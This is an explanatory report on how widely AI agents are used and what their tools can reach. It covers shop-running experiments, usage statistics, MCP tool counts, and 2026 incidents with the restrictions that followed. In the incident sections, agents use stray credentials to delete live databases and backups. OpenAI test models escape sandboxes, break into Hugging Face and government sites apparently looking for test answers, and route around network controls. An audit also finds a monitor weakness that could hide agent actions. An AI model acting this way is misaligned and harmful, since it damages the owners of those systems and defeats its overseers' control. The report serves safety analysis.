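Some experiments have given agents real money to manage for weeks. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for checkout. The model, nicknamed Claudius, was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could also search the web, keep notes and message Andon Labs, whose staff restocked the shelves for an hourly fee. The staff also acted as the wholesalers, without telling Claudius.

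The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests quickly and refused to order harmful items, but it was bad at business. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, Claudius stocked up on metal cubes and sold them at a loss. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Employees also talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. When one pointed out that almost all its customers were getting the staff discount, Claudius announced an end to the codes, but it was offering them again within days.

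The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic gave Claudius better tools for tracking stock and costs, opened shops in New York and London, and added a second agent as chief executive to set targets and approve exceptions. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive gave more refunds and store credit, and approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for each one it refused. Anthropic suspected that the shop made money in spite of its chief executive, and that procedures such as checking costs before quoting a price helped more. The agents also wanted to agree a contract for onions at a fixed future price, which an American law of 1958 forbids, until an employee told them it was illegal.

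Wall Street Journal reporters who tried a similar machine in their newsroom persuaded it to give away its stock, including a games console, and it lost hundreds of dollars.

A spending cap would have prevented few of these losses, because Claudius lost most of the money by selling too cheaply. Anthropic's staff also enjoyed testing the shop's limits. Ordinary customers might do this less often, though some would do it for profit.

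Newer models still make bad purchases when left to decide. In a 2026 Visa benchmark, 22 models each tried 15 shopping tasks three times. The model had to find out what a simulated customer needed through conversation, then buy a suitable product, or nothing if nothing was suitable. The models failed 42.8% of the runs and bought something in 54% of those failures, so about 23% of all runs ended in a purchase that the graders rejected. The best model passed 82% of its runs. The benchmark did not test the payment itself. Visa sells services that promise to make shopping by agents more trustworthy.

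### Beside the other three classes

Of the four classes, agents that buy things have the least measured use. OpenAI's coding and work agents have about 20 million weekly users, and 40% of McKinsey's respondents from billion-dollar organisations reported scaling agents. Hodge could identify a few thousand dollars a month in agent payments. Muse is the one product that could change the ranking. Its 10 million set-ups put it in the same range as the largest computer-use agents, but the number of people who let it pay is unknown.

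Any coding agent that can reach a cloud token can run up bills, whether or not its user thinks of that as spending. If one in ten of those 20 million users had such a token within the agent's reach, 2 million agents could rent computing on somebody's account. Nobody seems to have published the real share, or how many of those accounts have a hard spending cap.

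## What share of all use of frontier models is agentic?

The agentic share of model use depends on whether you count users or generated text. In June 2026, fewer than 1% of the individuals who used OpenAI's two main products had used its agent, Codex, in the previous four weeks. But Codex produced about a sixth of the text those products generated for individuals, and nearly two-thirds of the text they generated for organisations.

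### Codex against ChatGPT

The most complete figures come from Johnston and colleagues, who compared Codex with ChatGPT among people on personal plans (free or paid), people on business and enterprise plans, and OpenAI's own staff. They counted everything in Codex as agentic and everything in ChatGPT as conversation, but acknowledge that the line is not sharp, since ChatGPT can search the web and run code, and some people only ask Codex questions. Their comparison leaves out API traffic and all other companies' models.

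| Measure, June 2026 | Individuals | Organisations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users who used Codex in the past 28 days | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of output tokens | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex tokens per Codex user, as a multiple of ChatGPT tokens per user | about 20 or more | about 10 | about 500 |

The bottom row is a calculation from the other two. Suppose 1,000 individuals generate a million output tokens, and 10 of them use Codex. Codex accounts for 165,000 of the tokens, or 16,500 per Codex user. ChatGPT accounts for the other 835,000, or 835 per person, since nearly everyone uses it. The Codex figure is about 20 times the ChatGPT figure. The real share of individuals who use Codex is below 1%, so the real multiple is higher. If the share were 0.7%, the multiple would be 28.

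The multiple is lower in organisations, probably because more of their staff have tried Codex, including some light users. The individuals who have adopted it so far are unusually heavy users.

### Counting people

These figures count anyone who made one request in four weeks as a Codex user. But the denominator also includes everyone who asked ChatGPT a single question in that time, and ChatGPT has many casual users. The share is similar in OpenAI's weekly counts, where the 10 million people who used its agents each week in July were a little under 1% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users.

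Just above 0% of organisations' users used Codex in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). The share reached 17% in less than a year.

Counting by product also misses people who use agents inside ChatGPT. In the June figures, someone who had ChatGPT run code on a spreadsheet counted only as a chat user. The problem will grow once OpenAI merges ChatGPT Work into ordinary chat, because product user counts will then be a poor guide to how many people use agents.

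### Counting tokens

An agent writes commands, code and messages at every step of a task, so it produces far more text per request than a chatbot does. A token count therefore gives more weight to long jobs. Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude, found that work conversations that built an app in its chat application and Cowork used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation. A typical explanation used about a fifth of the median, so one app counts for as much as about 15 explanations.

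Johnston's team does not give a combined figure for individuals and organisations. It must lie between 16.5% and 63.3%, and would be about 40% if each group generated half of the tokens.

The share has probably risen since June. OpenAI's agents had about four times as many weekly users in August as Codex had at the start of June. If the tokens that individuals generated with agents had grown as fast, and their chat use had stayed flat, the 16.5% would have risen to 44%. The true figure is probably lower, because newcomers tend to use a product less than early adopters do, and chat use was probably growing too.

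OpenAI separately reports that Codex produced 64% of its enterprise customers' output tokens in June. This supports the 63.3% only weakly, because both figures come from OpenAI's records and largely the same customers. In the same data, the top tenth of firms generated 8.3 times as many output tokens per active user as firms near the middle of the ranking, up from 2.6 times in January. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3. OpenAI interprets this to mean that many typical firms still use simple chat assistants. Agents can therefore produce most enterprise tokens even if most firms mainly use chat.

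### The average engineer and all engineers

Johnston and colleagues found that Codex accounted for 88.3% of all tokens generated by engineers at organisations, but Codex's share of each engineer's tokens averaged 26.8%.

The average user's Codex share and Codex's share of all tokens can differ this much because a few people generate most of the tokens. In a group of ten engineers, for example, nine might only chat and generate 1,000 tokens each, while the tenth works entirely in Codex and generates 91,000. The average engineer's Codex share would be 10%, because nine have a share of zero, but Codex would account for 91% of the group's tokens.

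Lawyers show the same pattern at a lower level, with 1.9% for the average lawyer and 17.6% for all of their tokens. The average better reflects how a typical person works with AI. Headlines usually use the total, which better reflects how OpenAI's computing time is used. Both figures cover only firms where OpenAI has good information on job titles.

### Counting turns

A turn is one user request and everything the model does in response. In the week before 11 June, the model called at least one outside tool in 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns.

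By this measure, ChatGPT probably hosts more tool use than Codex. Codex would need to handle more than 36% as many turns as ChatGPT (21.9 divided by 60.3) to account for most of the tool-calling turns. That is very unlikely, because Codex had about 5 million weekly users at the time and ChatGPT had hundreds of millions. Many of ChatGPT's calls are presumably web searches, which only read. Johnston's team warns that tool use is an imperfect proxy for agency, since a simple conversation can include a search and some agentic work needs few tools. About two in five Codex turns used no tools.

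Counting turns also understates what agents do, because an agent gets more done per turn. Anthropic found that the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. A count of turns would therefore give the chat version 13 times as much weight as the agent version of the same job.

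Requests are also getting bigger. Johnston and colleagues estimate that the share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request that would take a person more than an hour rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% in May 2026. A model estimated how long the work would take, and OpenAI treats these estimates as showing a direction more than an exact amount.

### "The new default"

In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim about agents' share of use. They call agentic use "the new default" and argue that the median request is now part of a loop in which a model reasons, calls tools and carries a long context from step to step. They work at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and at OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to hundreds of models from many companies. Their data cover more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter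 traffic, most of it from November 2024 to November 2025. They had records of each request's size, timing and model, but not its text.

They infer this from several trends. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rose from almost none of the tokens in early 2025 to more than half. Requests that ended in a tool call made up a growing share of tokens. The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to over 6,000. Programming rose from roughly 11% of tokens in early 2025 to more than 50% by November.

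The rise of reasoning models is weak evidence of agentic use, because people also use them to answer ordinary questions. Only the tool-call trend measures agents directly. Aubakirova and colleagues report that it rose steadily through the year, apart from a jump in May that came largely from one big account. If one customer can visibly move the trend, its other movements are harder to interpret too. Aubakirova and colleagues do not claim that tool calls had reached a majority, and elsewhere they write only that agents will take over most use "soon enough, if not already".

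The claim about the median request does not follow from the data, because token shares and average lengths say little about medians. Programming prompts on OpenRouter were three to four times as long as general ones. If programming made up half of all tokens, it would account for only an eighth to a quarter of requests, depending on whether "general" includes the programming prompts themselves. The median request would then have nothing to do with programming, though it could still belong to some other kind of agent. (One chart in the study describes the programming figure as a share of queries. If that label is right and the text is wrong, programming did make up most requests.)

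OpenRouter's token count gives agents even more weight than OpenAI's does, because it includes the tokens a model reads as well as those it writes. Models on OpenRouter read about 15 tokens for each one they wrote. An agent's harness resends the whole conversation at every step, so each file or error message is counted at every step that follows.

An agent might start with 5,000 tokens of instructions and code and add 1,000 tokens at each step. If it rereads everything at each step, it will have read 95,000 tokens after ten steps and written perhaps 4,000. A chatbot question might take 500 tokens and its answer 400. OpenRouter counts both input and output tokens, so the agent's task equals 110 such exchanges. It equals only ten if we count output tokens alone, as Johnston's team did.

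The programming figures have further weaknesses. OpenRouter labelled about 0.25% of prompts and responses, all from customers who had agreed to share data in return for a discount. The labelling software processes at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt. If those characters are a coding tool's standing instructions, the software may label the request as programming even when the user asks for something unrelated. Most of the analyses leave out requests without a clear category. Consistent labels began only in May 2025, so the basis for the 11% programming share reported for early that year is unclear. The programming share also includes non-agentic use, such as pasting an error message into a chat window.

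OpenRouter's customers are also unusual. Aubakirova and colleagues acknowledge that these customers lean towards developers, and that the data exclude companies' direct use of the models, private internal systems and models that people run on their own machines. Besides programming, customers make heavy use of models for roleplay and interactive fiction. Models whose weights anyone can download served about a third of OpenRouter's tokens, and more than half of those went to roleplay and interactive fiction, or about a sixth of all tokens on the platform.

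Agents probably accounted for a large and growing share of the tokens that passed through OpenRouter in late 2025, and coding agents have become much more common since. But the study does not show that agents were the default even on OpenRouter, and it has little bearing on the hundreds of millions of people who use only a chat application.

### Claude

The Economic Index edition covering spring 2026 does not give the agentic share of use for Anthropic's models. It reports that Claude sessions increasingly consist of long agentic tasks, whereas a year earlier most were conversations. But most of its results pool chat with Cowork, which is an agent.

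Those pooled results still look a lot like chat. Explanations were the most common output, at 17% of conversations, followed by documents and reports at 15% and guidance at 11%. Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. Personal matters accounted for around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends, when people make fewer slide decks and ask for more help with medical questions and investments. Claude Code and API traffic had lower rates of personal use, which fits with people adopting agents first for work.

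Anthropic also measures "automation", counting a conversation as automated if the user hands over a task with little further input, whether in one instruction or by passing back corrections. Automated use need not be agentic. For example, a request to translate a document counts as automated, though the model needs no tools for it and stays at access level 0. Software that sends thousands of customer reviews through the API to be labelled positive or negative is also automated use. A high automation share in API traffic would therefore be evidence that people have little involvement in each request, but not that the model can do anything beyond returning text.

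Anthropic reports that Claude Code sessions ran on Opus, its most capable widely sold line, 54% of the time, compared with 10% for chat and Cowork. If Claude Code made up a fifth of all sessions, it would make up about 57% of Opus sessions. Agents therefore likely account for a much larger share of the strongest models' use than of all use, and many casual chat users never use those models.

Claude's users differ from the public, and probably from ChatGPT's users too. Anthropic linked survey responses from about 9,700 fairly active users to their usage records. About 30% worked in computing and mathematical jobs, which account for a similar share of Claude usage but 4% of American employment. Only 12% were women, and the share of their sessions in Claude Code was 6.3 percentage points lower than for men in similar occupations. The difference between Claude's and ChatGPT's users is probably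 enough on its own to make agents' share of use higher at Anthropic than at OpenAI, though any estimate of how much higher would be a guess.

### Counting money

The agentic share of revenue would probably fall between the agentic shares of users and tokens. A $20 subscriber pays the same whether they ask for recipes or run an agent every evening, so subscription revenue is spread more evenly across users than tokens are. Heavy users often buy more expensive plans or pay for extra use, though. API customers pay by the token, so their spending follows token use more closely, but providers charge less for text that a model has recently read, and agents reread a lot of text.

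Programming on OpenRouter cost close to the median price of $0.73 per million tokens, so its share of spending is probably broadly similar to its share of tokens. Measuring agents' share of spending at OpenAI and Anthropic would require splitting each company's sales between chat and agents. Claude Code's annualised sales were over $14 billion in June, so agent sales are large, but that figure is not a share of the total and leaves out customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's API.

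### Inside the AI companies

The people who build the models have fewer obstacles to using agents than anyone else. OpenAI's staff know the models well, have no usage limits, and share tips and ready-made workflows. Their managers also want them to use agents.

Codex grew from a small share of OpenAI workers' tokens to most of them in about ten months. Until August 2025, the average worker generated less than 10% of their tokens in Codex, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026). By December, the average engineer generated most of their tokens there. Lawyers and recruiters hardly used Codex in January 2026, but they generated about 20% of their tokens in it by early April and about 75% within another month. The average lawyer or recruiter now generates more than 85% of their tokens in Codex, and the average engineer generates 99%.

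Heavy users again dominate the total behind the 99.8% in the table, since the figure for the average worker is more than 85%. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* (2026) reports that about 98% of OpenAI's employees use Codex, up from roughly 40% in August 2025.

OpenAI employees are also more likely than outside users to run several agents at once. In one week in June, 28.6% of employees who used Codex had five or more agents running at once at some point. Only 10.7% never ran two together, compared with about two-thirds of outside users. The outside figure is hard to reconcile with the report that about half of all users had several tasks running on a given day, but the two counts may define a task differently. The median employee's agents worked for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours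 a day, which is possible because several agents worked at the same time.

People now also do work outside their own jobs. More than a quarter of what staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. The median researcher generated 56 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many. These figures measure how much text the models produced, and the amount of work done did not necessarily grow in proportion.

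Anthropic's best-known figure for its own staff is that Claude wrote roughly 90% of code contributions in September 2026. This covers only finished code, so it leaves out the legal memos and research notes that staff also ask for, and any agent-written code that was thrown away. It can't be compared with OpenAI's 99.8%, though both figures suggest that AI developers now rely on agents for most of their technical work.

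### Forecast or exception?

OpenAI presents its staff as a preview of other workplaces. Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI as unrepresentative, but they also find that other organisations in mid-2026 looked much as OpenAI had in the second half of 2025, with engineers far ahead of other departments in using Codex. Engineers outside OpenAI generated an average of 26.8% of their tokens in Codex, five times the share at the start of the year. If other organisations are six to twelve months behind OpenAI and keep the same pace, their average engineer would generate most tokens in Codex by about the end of 2026. OpenAI could check this prediction against its own records.

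The main reason to doubt that all other firms are following OpenAI's path with a delay is that typical firms are not yet catching up with the leaders. The gap in tokens per user between the top tenth of firms and the middle has tripled in half a year, while typical firms' use grew only about two- to threefold over a whole year. The top firms may well be following OpenAI, but it is too early to tell whether the others will, because a gap also widens in the early stages of a change that eventually reaches everybody.

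Other firms also lack the conditions that helped OpenAI. The jump among its lawyers and recruiters came during an internal push with training sessions and regular feedback. Johnston's team describes this push, although The Next Web criticised the study for not addressing whether the company encouraged staff to use Codex. A law firm could run training sessions too, but it would have to pay for the tokens, and McKinsey's survey found that running costs were already holding some organisations back.

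Johnston and colleagues compare the adoption of agents to factories' switch from steam engines to electric motors. At first, owners replaced one large engine with one large motor and kept the same layout. The big gains came decades later, when they rebuilt their plants around many small motors. They argue that agents could spread faster because an office can try a new way of working without rebuilding anything. That is true of a trial, but a company that wants agents to do most of its work must also connect them to its record systems, decide who checks the results and satisfy its security staff, and those steps take longer.

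Agentic use also depends on the type of work. Code suits agents because they can find the context they need in the project's files and tests show whether the result works. OpenAI acknowledges that much other office work is harder to specify and check. Among its enterprise customers, coding and operating software or agents make up nearly 75% of messages to agents, while writing is still the most common use of ChatGPT. At firms whose staff mainly write, agents may add to chat for some years without replacing it.

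All of these figures come from companies that sell the product, and no outsider has verified them. OpenAI is very unlikely to have invented the general pattern, because public code contains many traces of coding agents. The internal shares are less certain, because a company can influence what its employees do. In April 2026 Meta introduced a leaderboard that tracks how many tokens each team uses, according to The Next Web. Employees who know their managers are watching such a number can raise it by giving an agent a task when a short question would have been enough.

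OpenAI staff's use of agents is therefore a reasonable forecast for software companies that already use agents heavily, but a poor one for the typical employer over the next year or two. It hardly helps predict consumer use, because most people don't have a stream of long tasks to delegate outside work, and chatbots already answer everyday questions, such as those about recipes.

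## What can the tools do, and are they becoming more consequential?

Counts of users and tokens are a poor guide to what agents can change, since an agent that writes a million tokens of reports may alter less than one that sends a single payment. The most detailed public evidence of what agents' tools can do is Stein's March 2026 study of 177,436 tools that developers published for MCP between November 2024 and February 2026. It measures which tools exist and how often people download them. Accidents and break-ins in 2025 and 2026 are further evidence of what agents have reached in practice.

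### How Stein found and sorted the tools

One MCP server may contain a single tool or several dozen. Stein searched GitHub for projects with at least one star whose name, description, tags or documentation contained "mcp server", then added the servers listed on Smithery, a public registry. Stein removed duplicates, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 discard tutorials and unrelated code, and kept only servers whose documentation clearly described their tools. This left 19,388 of 73,338 candidates.

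The same language model then labelled every tool by its effect. Perception tools read data, as a web search does. Reasoning tools, such as calculators and planners, work on information the agent already has. Action tools include those for editing a file or clicking a button.

The model also labelled each server as narrow-purpose or general-purpose. A narrow-purpose server works with one defined system. Coinbase's, for example, lets an agent send cryptocurrency. A general-purpose server gives an agent access to the whole web or a whole computer.

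To estimate the stakes, Stein used O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Workers surveyed for O\*NET rate how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's reputation and finances, and their answers give each occupation a score from 0 to 100. The model matched each tool to one of 18,796 work tasks, choosing first among 12 broad fields, then among about 33 groups of tasks, then among about 47 tasks. Each tool gets the score of the occupation that does its matched task. Stein treats scores below 50 as low stakes and scores above 75 as high.

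Fourteen people with master's or doctoral degrees in machine learning checked the model's labels by each labelling 100 tools or servers without seeing its answers. For some labels, only six of them took part.

| What the raters judged | Agreement with the model | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Field of work, for whole servers | 78% | 0.32 |
| Field of work, for single tools | 74% | 0.57 |
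| Narrow or general purpose | 72% | 0.3 |
| How far a server can make payments | 83% | 0.42 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters can agree 78% of the time and still get a low kappa if most items belong to one category, because two people who always answered "software" would also agree. The labels for perception, reasoning and action are therefore fairly reliable, while those for generality are weak. The raters did not check the stakes scores directly. These depend on matching each tool to a single task, which Stein considers less reliable than matching it to a broad field.

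### From reading to acting

| Measure | At the start | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public tools | about 4,900 (January 2025) | about 177,000 |
| Monthly server downloads | 80,000 (January 2025) | 14 million |
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% (November 2024) | 65% |
| The same, for tools from registered companies | 21% (November 2024) | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% (November 2024) | 50% |
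| Servers with payment tools | 47 (January 2025) | 1,578 |
| New servers with signs of AI help | 6% (January 2025) | 62% |

Developers have published more reading tools than action tools, which make up only 36% of the total, but people download action tools more. Growth in action tools came first from connections to particular programs and later from general tools that operate a browser or a computer. About 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers involved tools that can act, whereas 95% of downloaded reading tools were narrow. Agents therefore tend to act where their tools restrict them least.

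Software development and other IT work account for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service come next, with 18% of the tools but only 5% of downloads. About half of the action-server downloads that Stein could locate came from the United States.

Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations such as computer systems administration, but finance has far more action tools than other high-stakes occupations. Stein also found tools for managing medication, filing taxes, navigating drones and drafting legal documents. In high-stakes occupations, the tools mostly handle the less consequential tasks. Medical tools, for example, process images but do not authorise prescriptions.

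The O\*NET score has a serious weakness here because it rates a person's job, which is a poor guide to the stakes of a particular action. A tool for editing files gets the same score whether the file holds a shopping list or a company's accounts. The problem is worse for general-purpose tools. A browser tool that the model matched to software testing would get a medium score even when its user is logged in to a payroll system. As downloads move towards general-purpose tools, the scores become a less accurate measure of what is at stake, and they probably underestimate it. Anthropic's risk scores avoid this problem because they rate individual tool calls.

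The label "action" also covers several access levels, including running code in a sandbox (level 2) and transferring money from a live account (level 3 or 4). A rise from 27% to 65% could therefore occur with a much smaller rise in high-leverage deployments. A tool's public description is not enough to determine its level because it does not include the user's credentials.

### What a download is worth

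The download figures cover 3,854 servers, about a fifth of the total, because only those appear in npm or in PyPI, the equivalent library for Python. The figures count installations, so someone who installs a server once and uses it every day adds one download, while a company that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every test may download the same server hundreds of times. Stein suggests the figures mainly reflect which tools developers are trying out.

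Stein also counts each installation as one use of every tool in the server, which gives large servers more weight. If 100 developers install a search server with one tool, and 10 install a browser server with 20 tools, 14 of which can take actions, Stein would count 300 uses. Of these, 140, or 47%, would be uses of action tools, although only 9% of the installations were of a server that can act. Browser servers often have many small tools for clicking, typing and scrolling, so this way of counting may explain some of the rise in action tools.

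Downloads are also very concentrated. The top 13 npm servers account for 79% of npm downloads, and the top 13 PyPI servers account for 43% of PyPI downloads. A wrong label on one of these servers, or a single popular new release, could move the overall share by several points.

The study misses much of what agents use every day. It does not capture people who switch on a ready-made connector in ChatGPT or Claude, or who use a server that somebody else hosts, because they download nothing. It also leaves out companies' private tools, which are the most likely to have access to payroll or customer records, and the shell and file editor built into coding agents, which need no server. Agents can therefore probably take a wider range of actions than the study shows.

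The sample leans towards programmers. Stein compared it with usage counts from Smithery, which also cover servers that run remotely. IT tools made up 80% of uses on Smithery and 90% of downloads in the sample, which suggests a modest bias, though Smithery's users are mostly developers too.

The shift from reading to acting is probably real. It fits the growth of coding and computer-use agents over the same months, and it appears in registered companies' tools as well as hobbyists' projects. The 65% figure is much less certain than the direction of the shift.

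### Payment tools, and tools that agents helped to build

The number of servers with payment tools grew about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026. All public tools grew about 36-fold, so payment tools seem to have grown no faster than the rest. Servers with payment tools make up about 8% of the servers in the study. A language model graded each server on a scale that runs from viewing payment history, through creating a payment request and paying through a company such as Stripe, to sending money directly. Stein describes the 1,578 servers as able to execute payments, but elsewhere defines the count as servers with any payment tools, so some may only show balances.

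Many of the new servers can pay in cryptocurrency, which worries financial regulators, partly because such payments get less oversight. A wallet server for Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official one followed in April. Hodge could find little spending by agents, which suggests that few people use these payment servers yet. Stein argues that tool counts are useful mainly as an early warning. The AI Security Institute has worked with the Bank of England on this kind of monitoring.

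Coding agents now help write many of the tools that other agents use. Stein looked for signs of AI help in each project's first month, using much the same traces as Robbes and colleagues. Stein found them in 28% of servers, and Claude Code accounted for 69% of those. The share among new servers started at only 6% in January 2025, partly because Claude Code did not exist yet.

The method misses cases where the agent left no mark. As a test, Stein ran the documentation of 197 projects through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. Pangram flagged 85 of the projects, and the original method had caught only 24 of those. The two methods don't measure quite the same thing, since some developers may have used a chatbot for the documentation and written the code themselves, but the 62% figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

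Stein points out that the supply of tools may soon stop depending on how many people can write them. If agents write reliable tools whenever they need one, they may never publish those tools, and counting public tools will then no longer work for monitoring agents.

### Accidents in customers' systems

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task when it deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, the agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the database and its backups in nine seconds. PocketOS later recovered the data.

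The company's founder, Jer Crane, had created that token to manage web addresses and did not know it also allowed deletion. When he asked the agent to explain what it had done, it wrote that it had guessed instead of checking and had broken its rules. This account is weak evidence of why it acted, because the model composed it afterwards. The token's permissions are better evidence of what the agent could reach, since a key made for one routine job let it delete the live database and the backups.

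In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for the test version and destroyed it. Backups restored only part of the data. Antipov (2026) reports the case in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* and describes it as a lesson in the harm unlimited permissions can cause. Stein also cites older cases, including one in which a coding tool wiped a software company's database in July 2025 and another in which an agent exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records.

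These cases do not show how often such accidents happen. Millions of people use coding agents, nobody keeps a register of accidents, and an owner who restores a backup in ten minutes has little reason to report one. The cases do confirm that a developer's stored keys pose a real risk. In each of the two 2026 cases, the agent had ordinary access to a live system and nobody had to approve the deletion.

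### Break-ins during developers' own tests

AI companies run their newest models in test environments that are supposed to be sandboxes. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so they may lack the safeguards of released models. These tests are therefore weaker evidence about how customers' agents behave, but good evidence about whether sandboxes contain the models.

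The best-known case is the breach of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, without their usual safety guardrails. The test environment gave them no direct internet access, according to OpenAI (2026), but they escaped it and entered Hugging Face's systems. Profile.ru's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that they reached a limited set of data and several accounts, apparently looking for answers to the test, which included some tasks designed to be impossible. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI has not named.

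OpenAI's models also entered Australian government websites during internal training and testing. According to The Geek's *OpenAI отключила прямой доступ к интернету для моделей на время обучения*, OpenAI says the access was unintended, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and admitted that the company had responded badly. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, on the technology site Lowyat.NET, calls the episode hacking.

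Over the summer, OpenAI's agents also found developers' keys for a US Department of Education service and used them to collect data, all of it public. They took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and, without being asked, posted it elsewhere on the internet. Condon (2026) also reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the evaluation group Transluce saw agents, apparently OpenAI's, try and fail to hack into a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

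On 20 September an agent that OpenAI was training reached the internet again. It was supposed to answer a research question using a stored copy of the web, but when its searches failed, it found a gap in the network controls and sent about 20 questions to an outside chatbot. The harm was small, but an automatic stop did not work. Staff ended the run by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

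OpenAI has reviewed its models' activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Most known cases come from OpenAI, but that may partly reflect how thoroughly it has looked. Anthropic, Google and Meta have had similar incidents, according to Exame's *OpenAI pausa treinamento de modelo avançado após 'fuga' de agentes* (2026).

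The PocketOS agent used a key that its owner had left accessible. OpenAI's test models got into systems that nobody had meant them to access. So a list of the credentials a sufficiently capable model holds shows only the minimum it can access.

### What developers restricted afterwards

After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters on any job that let them execute code or use tools, according to its 18 August statement. Parts of its training stopped for two weeks. Its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, stayed on hold for longer.

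OpenAI also widened its monitoring. It had previously focused on its staff's use of the strongest models and on the largest training runs, and had not covered every job that used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The new system scans a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use, according to Profile.ru. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

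The September escape led OpenAI to a broader halt, and on 25 September it announced that it had stopped "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. It said it would not restart the escaped model, although the training signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. Exame noted that OpenAI did not say how long the pause would last, which other models it covered, or whether it applied to tools without internet access.

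OpenAI ended that pause on 1 October, six days after the announcement, and resumed training and running its most advanced models in its research systems, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). OpenAI made this public on 23 October.

OpenAI's models in training keep their browsers, computer-use tools and coding environments, but these now connect to a stored copy of the web instead of live sites. Agents can communicate only with agents they have permission to contact. OpenAI intends to keep live access closed until better safeguards justify opening it, but has not said what those safeguards would be, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*.

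Cutting a training system off from the internet is hard because thousands of researchers build and change the environments and need them to reach many resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that full physical separation would mean moving research teams into the data centres. OpenAI chose to block network connections instead, but after July it had left a few open for purposes such as logging and authentication. When it set its own agents to attack the system, they found weaknesses in almost all of those services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI reported that none offered an easy route to the internet that its monitors would have missed, and that it had fixed the weaknesses.

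Outsiders have checked only part of this. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed OpenAI's internal system earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, The Straits Times reports.

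Anthropic began limiting its newest models' access to the open internet two weeks before OpenAI announced its own change, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

OpenAI's latest statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), keeps the ban on live internet access in training. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment that uses tools, and most external ones. It has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

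These restrictions mostly apply to models before release. A released model still works on live websites and in its users' accounts, because that is what customers buy it for. OpenAI plans to rely most on sandboxes and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own behaviour and product controls as its access grows. A restriction on training would not have saved PocketOS's database, because the agent that deleted it was a released product using its owner's key.

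## How closely do people supervise these agents?

A person can supervise an agent by approving its actions in advance, by watching and interrupting it, or by checking the result afterwards. Only approval comes before any damage. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which left no time to interrupt it, and a check afterwards could only confirm that the data had gone. Users of coding agents have still been moving from approval to watching and checking, and in August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code's default setting in the same direction.

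### A million tool calls

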